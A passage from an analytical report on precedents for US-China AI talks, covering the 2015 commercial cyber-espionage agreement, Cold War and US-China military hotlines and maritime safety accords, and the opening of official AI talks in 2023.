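6. What did the leaders' meeting add? NASA and Soviet officials had settled the docking plan in April 1972, and the summit turned it into a public commitment with a date. Deng's visit to Washington gave negotiators a deadline, and they finished within a month of the first Chinese draft. The 2024 renewal, which officials signed without their leaders, took more than a year.

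## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets over computer networks to help its companies. The rule did not cover spying for government purposes, which both governments meant to continue. This is the closest precedent for the AI talks of 2026, because a summit between the same two countries set a rule for a digital technology. Detected break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell by about 90 percent between 2014 and 2016. But the fall began more than a year before the presidents met, and by 2018 the United States was accusing China of violating the agreement.

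### Two kinds of spying

In commercial espionage, a government steals a company's designs, prices or plans for a competitor to use, whereas in state espionage it steals information for its own ministers, generals and diplomats. International law does not clearly forbid peacetime spying, and most large governments practise it. American officials had argued for years that stealing for companies was different and that the United States did not do it.

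The Chinese government had reasons to doubt this. In 2013 and 2014 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, to report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. The US government answered that it had not passed anything on to American firms. The distinction also suited the United States, because its companies stood to lose more secrets than they could gain.

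The rule agreed in September 2015 would not have covered a theft disclosed that June, in which hackers took the personnel and security-clearance records of about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. It would not have applied because the records were valuable to an intelligence service but of little use to a manufacturer. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and spoke of the operation with some professional admiration.

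The agreement covered only commercial espionage, so *s*, the effect of signing on the shelved dispute, was close to zero for both governments. American agencies gave up nothing they admitted to doing, and Chinese agencies could keep collecting military and political secrets.

### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published evidence that Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had been stealing data from companies for years. Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi at their summit in California that June, but Snowden's first disclosures appeared days before it and weakened his position.

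In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the unit, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. They had allegedly stolen from companies including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors. The officers were in China and unlikely to stand trial. The Chinese government denied the charges and suspended a working group on cyber issues that the two countries had set up the year before.

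Sanctions would have hurt China more than an agreement. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious hacking. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, newspapers reported that US officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese firms. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

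Before his state visit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for four days of talks, and officials settled most of the terms before Xi arrived. Obama kept the threat of sanctions open when he announced the agreement. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he said, according to NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage*.

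### The wording, and the dialogue behind it

Each government published the terms in its own list of results from the visit, and the presidents signed no document. The central commitment, as worded in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), is that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

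An accuser therefore has to show who stole the information, why they stole it, and that a government did it or knew about it. The purpose clause separates commercial from state espionage. Without it, the sentence would also have banned the theft of a missile design from a defence contractor, and neither government would have accepted that.

The Chinese list also has a broader passage, in a part on technology trade, about the misappropriation of trade secrets by any means, not only by computer. It adds that companies should not use illegal methods to gain a commercial advantage. But here the two countries only "affirm" that states "should not" misappropriate trade secrets, which is weaker than agreeing that they will not.

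The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side replied, and a hotline would handle problems with requests. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and China's minister of public security, Guo Shengkun, led the Chinese one. The ministers' job did not include deciding whether either government had broken the rule on theft.

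The ministers met three times while Obama was in office. In December 2015 they agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2015). Officials ran a practice exercise the following April. In June 2016 the two sides settled the procedures for the hotline and planned to test it before September (*Joint Summary of Outcomes*, 2016). The Chinese ministry reported in August that the hotline was working. In December both sides repeated the pledge on theft, kept up a joint status report on cases, and recommended meeting once a year instead of twice (U.S. Department of Justice, *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2016).

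Much of this work concerned ordinary crime, such as child pornography, email fraud and online gun sales. The two police forces wanted the same thing in these cases, and they could cooperate without either government admitting anything.

China made a similar agreement with Britain within a month, and the Group of 20 accepted the same rule in November 2015 (Segal 2016, *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). Australia and Canada reached their own agreements with China in 2017.

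### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. Its report *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) examined 72 groups that the company believed to be working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye drew on break-ins it had investigated for clients, networks it monitored and alerts from its products. It counted a "compromise" whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside. To link a break-in to a group, its analysts compared tools, targets, working hours and traces such as language settings in the malware.

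The company found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on networks in the United States and 80 on networks elsewhere. It also charted how many were active each month.

| Period | Active compromises in a month |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | about 60 |
| April 2014 | more than 70 |
| From autumn 2015 | fewer than 10 |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 |

FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the figures for April 2014 and May 2016, which imply a fall of more than 90 percent. The monthly numbers add up to far more than 262 because a hacker who stayed in a network for half a year was active in each of those months. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. It also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thought the Chinese government might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

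Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four semiconductor firms. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and packed files on navigation software into archives, usually the last step before removing them. In Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), FireEye's Laura Galante said her company had not seen anyone complete a theft in 2015 or 2016, though FireEye's report mentions data stolen from a semiconductor firm as late as July 2015.

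These numbers have several weaknesses as a test of the agreement. They cover only the intrusions one company could see. The blog emptywheel noted at the time that the report did not break the decline down, and that the latest counts might rise as victims discovered old break-ins. Mandiant put the median time from break-in to discovery in 2015 at 146 days, so the figures for early 2016 were probably too low, but late discovery cannot explain a decline that began two years earlier. More fundamentally, FireEye counted intrusions into government bodies as well as companies, for any purpose. The rule forbade only some of these intrusions, and nobody outside China knows how many.

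That June, a senior official said the Obama administration was not ready to declare China fully compliant, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

### Why the intrusions fell

The agreement cannot have caused a decline that started in 2014, but the American pressure that led to it might have. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had overseen the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, stressed the indictment of the five officers. The dates fit, since the charges came in May 2014 and the intrusions began to fall within weeks. But the officers lost little beyond the chance to travel, and the threat of sanctions became serious only in 2015, when the decline was well under way.

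Xi's reorganisation of the army is another possible explanation for the decline. He wanted hacking units under central control and working on military tasks, and at the end of 2015 he put them into a new Strategic Support Force. That was too late to explain the first eighteen months of the decline, although the preparations may have disrupted the units earlier. The reorganisation also helps explain who did the hacking afterwards. The 2014 indictment named army officers, while the main American cases of 2018 named people linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

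Xi's campaign against corruption had begun in early 2013. Some Chinese hackers seem to have used government time and equipment to rob companies for private clients, which the campaign treated as misuse of state resources. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) links the campaign to the American indictments, an explanation that fits the early date. Goldsmith suggests that by publishing names and methods, Washington showed China's leaders what their own people were doing, and Xi used the information to discipline them. On this account, the United States helped Xi do something he already wanted to do, and the threat of punishment mattered less. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement, infers this from FireEye's findings and remarks by Carlin, and no Chinese document has confirmed it.

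Better concealment may also explain part of the fall, though probably not most of it. Segal points out that a lack of evidence does not prove that the thefts stopped, and quotes Dave Aitel, a former NSA official: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." American prosecutors later described a Chinese group, APT10, that from about 2014 broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems. One such break-in gave access to many clients, and a client might see only its own contractor logging in. But for concealment to explain most of the fall, dozens of separate groups would have had to improve at about the same time, and FireEye found no coordinated change in their methods. One group, for example, attacked chemical companies with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016.

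Some of them may have turned elsewhere. Segal cites a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

Most likely, exposure and Xi's campaign against freelance hacking began the decline, and the wish for a successful state visit pushed it further. The agreement probably helped keep the numbers low for a year or two. By most American accounts, commercial hacking rose when relations with Washington worsened. This supports giving the agreement some credit, because hacking should have stayed low if reorganisation and discipline were the whole explanation.

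### The Section 301 findings and the later indictments

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China used four unfair practices to acquire technology, one of which was breaking into American companies' networks to obtain valuable business information. USTR's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* estimates the damage from all four at $50 billion a year, with no separate figure for hacking. President Trump ordered tariffs in response to the findings.

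USTR said that China had violated the 2015 agreement. In July, however, a State Department official said only that the department was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November, USTR said that the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated since March (FreightWaves, *USTR*). USTR was arguing for tariffs, so its findings carry less weight than a neutral audit would, but no neutral body was responsible for conducting one.

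Indictments offer more detail. Four cases from 2017 to 2020 show how hard it was to establish a breach even with names and dates.

| Made public | Accused | Period of the hacking | Alleged link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Three people at Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou | 2011–2017 | None in the indictment |
| October 2018 | Intelligence officers in Jiangsu province and their recruits | 2010–2015 | Officers directed the theft of jet-engine designs |
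| December 2018 | Two members of APT10 | 2006–2018 | They worked with the Ministry of State Security |
| July 2020 | Two former classmates from Chengdu | 2009–2020 | They stole partly for the ministry and partly for themselves |

The Boyusec hackers took files on a satellite-positioning product from Trimble, an American company, in January 2016. This was commercial theft after the agreement, but prosecutors did not say the Chinese government had ordered it. The Jiangsu case involved both the state and a commercial target, but the hacking it described ended in May 2015, four months before the agreement. The APT10 case comes closest to proving a breach. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's commitment, and Britain and other allies joined the accusation. The Chinese government denied it.

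### A rule that depends on intent

Whether a cyber-intrusion breaches the 2015 rule depends on its purpose. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, forbids nuclear explosions above ground whatever their purpose, so nobody has to ask why a government set off a bomb.

To show that China broke the rule, an American official must establish that a break-in took place, that a particular group carried it out, that the government ordered or knowingly supported it, and that the aim was to help a company. If, to use an invented figure, the official is 90 percent sure of each point once the earlier ones are settled, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. That might justify a complaint but hardly sanctions, and in practice the last two points are much less certain than the first two.

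The word "knowingly" is hard to apply because the hackers include soldiers, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers. FireEye doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree, and Goldsmith pointed out that a government can avoid breaking this part of the rule by not asking what its contractors do.

Purpose is even harder to establish, because the same stolen file can serve both an army and a company. FireEye gave navigation technology as an example, and said no one could classify such a theft with certainty without seeing how the thief used the data. A better jet engine helps an air force and an airliner manufacturer, and in China the state owns both. The presidential memorandum that ordered the 2018 tariffs (Federal Register, 2018) listed military modernisation and economic development together among the goals the thefts served. A Chinese official could cite it as evidence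 that the hacking was ordinary state espionage.

Even a government with good evidence may not want to use it. *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, noted that Washington might be unwilling to reveal how it had identified a hacker. The best proof of intent would be a message from inside a Chinese ministry, and the United States could obtain one only by spying, which the agreement did not cover.

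China likewise had no way to check whether the NSA shared what it learned about Huawei with American companies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026 that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

### From the trade war to 2026

The new Trump administration at first kept the arrangement. It replaced the cybercrime dialogue with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which reaffirmed the 2015 commitments at its only meeting, in October 2017. Tariffs followed in 2018, and the two governments resorted to public accusations.

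The tariffs may have removed China's main reason for restraint. Beijing had gained little from the rule itself, because it did not accuse the United States of stealing for American companies on any large scale. It had gained by avoiding economic penalties, but once Washington imposed penalties anyway, partly over hacking, China had little left to gain from keeping the promise.

Trade secrets then returned to the agenda in the trade agreement of January 2020, as part of a bargain that also covered tariffs and farm purchases. China promised to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft under its own law. The promise obliged China to punish thieves but did not mention theft by the government.

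USTR's May 2024 review of the tariffs found that China had become "even more aggressive" in some respects, particularly hacking. By then American officials were more worried about state espionage than commercial theft. In 2023 and 2024 they reported that Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport operators, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a war, and had broken into several large telephone companies. The 2015 rule did not cover these intrusions.

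In March 2025 US prosecutors charged two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which had run China's side of the cybercrime dialogue, with directing hackers for hire. That October China accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. The two governments no longer rely on the 2015 agreement, though neither has formally renounced it. Shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, Kimmel called the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" and warned the AI negotiators, who might discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks, against repeating the mistake.

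### The six questions

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? On paper it is, since it names a forbidden act. In practice a government can nearly always offer a permitted purpose, or say that it did not know.

2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? No. Security companies can detect a break-in from the victim's side, but proving its purpose usually takes espionage.

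3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? The theft of the personnel records in 2015 did not prevent the agreement, and the talks continued through a tense 2016 in the South China Sea. They did not survive the trade war, which was partly about commercial theft itself. The earlier working group had collapsed within hours of the 2014 indictments.

4. Was there displacement? Yes. Some hackers apparently turned to Russia, and the intrusions that alarmed Washington most by 2024 were of the kind the rule allowed.

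5. Did it lead to a further agreement? The norm spread to the Group of 20 and to several bilateral agreements within two years. Between Washington and Beijing, the only sequel was the trade-secrets chapter of 2020, which came out of a tariff dispute.

6. What did the leaders' meeting add? It supplied the deadline. Sanctions on the eve of a state visit would have humiliated Xi, so his officials had a reason to settle in September that they had lacked in the spring. The visit could not supply the same pressure once it was over.

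## Hotlines and military contacts between rivals, and why some went unanswered

The 2015 espionage agreement was hard to enforce because it depended on intent. Hotlines and safety talks between armed forces mostly avoid this problem. They are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may own, so rivals ought to find them easy to agree on and keep. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972, and they used both until the end of the Cold War. The United States and China have had similar arrangements since 1998, but China has repeatedly declined calls or cancelled meetings, often when American officials most wanted to talk.

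### A teleprinter between Washington and Moscow

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter that took more than ten hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later Khrushchev had his answer read out on Moscow radio, because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable.

Both governments had proposed better communications before the Cuban missile crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, records that the Soviet Union offered them in July 1962, but only as part of its plan for general disarmament. That December the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures together or one at a time. The Soviet Union dropped its condition, and negotiators signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and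 hoped that larger agreements would follow.

The hotline carried typed text rather than speech, over a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, which gave both governments time to think and a written record. Operators encrypted each message with a random, single-use key on paper tape, so neither side had to reveal its own cipher machines. The American terminal was in the Pentagon.

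The agreement, FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), obliges each government to keep its end of the hotline working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators worked around the clock and sent test messages every hour, so they would soon notice a breakdown.

The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Johnson that morning, and the two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt. Kosygin passed the message on to Cairo.

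Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The messages let each leader know what the other was saying, though they didn't settle the war or make the two agree about it. The two governments used the hotline again in the 1973 war, and later added satellite circuits and fax machines.

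### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the 1960s Soviet and American warships shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its crew.

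Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval officers did much of the negotiating. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev. Its main rules are practical:

- A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and must not hamper the other ship's manoeuvres.
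- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and may not shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots must take great care near the other side's ships and aircraft, above all near a carrier that is launching or landing planes. They may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects that could endanger them.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

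The negotiators left out several disputes. The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the US Navy refused because they would have restricted its surveillance. The agreement does not cover submerged submarines. It also does not limit where either navy may sail, so the Americans could keep operating near Soviet coasts despite Soviet objections.

Each navy reported incidents to the other through its attaché at the embassy. Once a year a delegation led by an admiral travelled to the other country to review the incidents, often with photographs and film. The meetings were private, which made it easier for an officer to admit that a captain had behaved badly.

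American accounts usually report more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and fewer than half as many within a few years of the agreement. Neither navy published a consistent count, and relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement cannot be credited with the whole decline. The 1973 war is better evidence of its effect, because the two navies still mostly kept to the rules when more than 90 Soviet ships gathered in the Mediterranean near the Sixth Fleet and American forces worldwide went on alert.

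The annual reviews also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut back many other contacts. In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot an American officer in East Germany, and a quarrel over how to receive the Soviet delegation delayed that year's review by some months. The navies then resumed their usual schedule.

### An agreement to meet and a telephone link

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings on safety at sea, but unlike the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it has no rules for ships or aircraft. The two militaries added those only in 2014 and 2015, in a separate, non-binding text.

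The main dispute was over American surveillance near China. China holds that foreign forces need its consent to gather intelligence in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States disagrees. The 1998 agreement let the two militaries discuss how to avoid accidents without settling whether the American planes and ships should be there.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours they did not take his calls. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, but they did not use it to resolve the crisis.

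China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Washington said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The two militaries used the 1998 agreement to discuss the collision only after diplomats had ended the crisis, at a special meeting in Guam that September.

The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese defence ministries opened in 2008. Officials normally arrange a call in advance, and either side can decline. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing called it a civilian airship. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the link but, as Kimmel recounts, the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later explained that the United States had failed to create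 a proper atmosphere for dialogue by using force.

### What China closed after Pelosi's visit

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China regards the island as its territory and took the visit as support for Taiwanese independence. Two days after she left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China would cancel three lines of military talks and suspend five kinds of civilian cooperation. The two governments restored these contacts at different speeds.

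| Talks | China's action | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Presidents agreed to resume in November 2022 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended | New working group met in January 2024 |

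The other three suspensions concerned criminal investigations and the return of illegal immigrants. The climate talks are the clearest case of spillover, since China faces floods and heatwaves too and gained nothing on climate by staying away. The maritime meetings were more closely related to the dispute, because any crisis over Taiwan would put more ships and aircraft near each other. China stopped discussing how to prevent collisions as the risk of one increased.

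President Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. That month the two governments also held their first talks on nuclear arms control in about five years. In July 2024 China suspended planning for a second round of these talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2024 its defence minister declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) called this the first breakdown in the military talks in a year. But the two countries' maritime safety meeting went ahead that month. By then China seemed more willing to refuse a public meeting between ministers than a quiet one between officers, although in 2022 it had cancelled both.

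### Safety device or sign of goodwill

US officials generally see a military channel as a safety device. They expect relations to be bad at times and want the channel to work then, because that is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. In their view, closing a channel in protest makes a dispute more dangerous.

Many Chinese analysts reject the premise that the patrols are inevitable and that only their dangers need managing. They compare a crisis channel to a seat belt that makes a speeding driver feel safer and go faster. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

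Suppose American planes make 1,000 flights a year near China, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crisis. That means one crisis every ten years on average. If a channel halves the chance, the average falls to one every twenty years. If the United States then doubles its flights, the risk returns to its original level, and China has twice as many flights near its coast. Even if the number of flights stays the same, China has given up some of the danger that might have persuaded Washington to reduce them. In the terms used earlier, *s* is negative for China because safer patrols benefit the United States.

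The evidence for this effect is thin. A Beijing research group that tracks American reconnaissance planes counted about 1,000 flights a year over the South China Sea in 2022 and 2023, and found no great change in 2024. If the channels had been encouraging the patrols, flights should have fallen when the channels closed and risen when they reopened. The Chinese argument is stronger as an objection of principle, since a government that considers the patrols illegitimate may not want to help make them routine.

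In a second Chinese view, contact is a sign of good relations, and a government can withdraw it when relations are bad. The defence ministry's 2023 remark about atmosphere fits this view. So does a statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), in which the ministry's spokesman hoped that better communication would "add positive factors" to the relationship. Because Washington wants the contacts more than Beijing does, China can also suspend them to punish the United States, which then has to ask for the talks to resume, while losing little itself.

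The United States has not always followed its own theory. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut most military contacts with China after the 2001 collision, and in 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese bases in the South China Sea. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon. Still, unlike China, the United States has mostly kept its crisis telephone lines out of such protests.

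The Soviet Union had a stronger reason than China has to want safety at sea. By 1972 its navy was operating all over the world, and its ships followed American ships about as often as the reverse, so both navies gained from the same rules. The Cuban crisis had also frightened both leaderships. Most close encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, and the two governments have not had a crisis between them as frightening as Cuba. These circumstances explain more of the difference than any special Chinese attitude to hotlines, and they suggest that China's interest may grow as its ships go farther from home.

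The talks may also matter less than leaders' orders to their pilots. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a sharp fall after the presidents met that November, before the maritime safety meetings resumed. New orders from Beijing probably reduced the danger first, and the meetings probably followed from the same political decision.

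### Who can answer

Mismatched ranks, as well as politics, have prevented some calls. In 2021 the staff of Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a conversation with General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the Chinese armed forces. China instead offered its defence minister, who was Austin's equal by protocol but did not command troops. Each side could say it had been willing to talk. Ranks don't match lower down either, because one American command covers the whole Indo-Pacific while China divides responsibility for its coast among several.

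Authority is a harder problem, because a Chinese officer who receives an urgent call can say little until the party leadership has decided on a position, and improvising carries a personal risk. In a crisis the leaders may also be waiting for facts. In 2001 they depended at first on reports from the naval forces involved in the collision. Not answering an early call can therefore be the safest choice for the officer.

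Personal acquaintance did not help Prueher in 2001, and it is even less reliable when counterparts lose their posts. In December 2023 General Liu Zhenli, chief of China's Joint Staff Department, held the first call in more than a year between the two countries' top officers, but in January 2026 the Chinese government put him under investigation.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | What the parties must do | Performance in crises |
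|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Heads of government, through operators on duty at all hours | Keep it running and deliver messages promptly | Used in 1967 and 1973 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Naval attachés, and admirals once a year | Follow the rules at sea and report incidents | Mostly kept in 1973, and reviews continued after 1979 |
| Maritime agreement, 1998 | Naval officers and defence officials | Meet regularly | Used after the 2001 crisis, cancelled in 2022 |
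| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Arrange calls by consent | Not connected in 2023 |

These cases suggest that, for governments to use a channel, someone must be on duty at both ends at all hours, with orders to accept messages and pass them upward. Staff should be able to accept a message without permission to answer it, and accepting it should not imply any concession. This is easier with text than with a voice call, because the recipient can acknowledge a message at once and reply when the leadership is ready. The two sides also need to agree in advance which offices will communicate and what kinds of event justify a message, and to test the line in quiet times. Most importantly, both governments must expect to need the channel. A government can still refuse to talk over a well-designed channel if it regards silence as useful, though it will have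 one less excuse.

### The memorandum promised in 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides were discussing better military communication channels, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). After the visit, both governments said they would speed up work on crisis communications, as Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. According to the Chinese list of results, published by Xinhua, the militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but the list gives no date or terms. It also includes the AI incident channel. Kimmel had already warned that a hotline for AI incidents might go unanswered, as the call over the balloon did.

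A US-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A civilian director from the Pentagon's policy office led the American delegation, and a senior colonel, the deputy head of a bureau for foreign military relations, led the Chinese one. Officials at this level can draft procedures but cannot order a theatre commander to answer a call. The delegations discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

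This time the delay seems to have come partly from Washington. *The United States and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian article, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. Negotiators were trying to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship and a warning from Xi to avoid major disruption over Taiwan, but mentions no military memorandum.

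Other contacts were working better. Officers met under the 1998 agreement in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed how well their forces had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. In Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and President Putin also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). China had dropped that subject in 2024, and the declaration gives no date for the talks and names no officials. None of these contacts has yet been tested in a new crisis over Taiwan.

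### The six questions

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? The hotline memorandum is precise about keeping the line open and delivering messages, but it does not require a leader to reply. The 1972 rules are clear about mock attacks and less so about safe distances. Under the 1998 agreement the main duty is to meet, and nothing obliges either side to take a call on the Defense Telephone Link.

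2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? Yes. A navy can film a dangerous manoeuvre without settling who had a right to be there, and a caller knows whether anyone answered.

3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? The two Soviet arrangements did. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea, and the 1972 agreement continued. The Chinese channels failed in 2022 and 2023, and the governments later revived them.

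4. Was there displacement? Not in the usual sense, since these measures capped nothing. Submarines, which the 1972 rules left out, went on following each other under water and sometimes collided. The Chinese fear of more patrols is a fear of displacement, but the flight counts do not bear it out.

5. Did it lead to a further agreement? The superpowers modernised the hotline three times and in 1989 agreed on a common reading of the right of passage they had fought over in the Black Sea. Washington and Beijing added rules for encounters in 2014 and 2015, and have promised the memorandum.

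6. What did the leaders' meeting add? The hotline needed none, and the navies had largely settled the 1972 agreement before Nixon reached Moscow. Summits have mattered more between the United States and China, where the presidents restarted military contacts in 2023 and ordered faster work in 2026. Channels that depend on the presidents' goodwill in this way are likely to close again when it runs out.

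## The first official US–China AI talks, 2023 to 2024

At their summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts between the United States and China and to begin talks on AI. Officials met for those talks only once in the following year, in Geneva in May 2024, and settled nothing. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to keep the dispute over chips out of the AI talks, but China raised it anyway, and the two governments never agreed to shelve it.

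### A clause at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists talks on AI among several areas for cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests. Biden told him the restrictions on advanced technology would continue.

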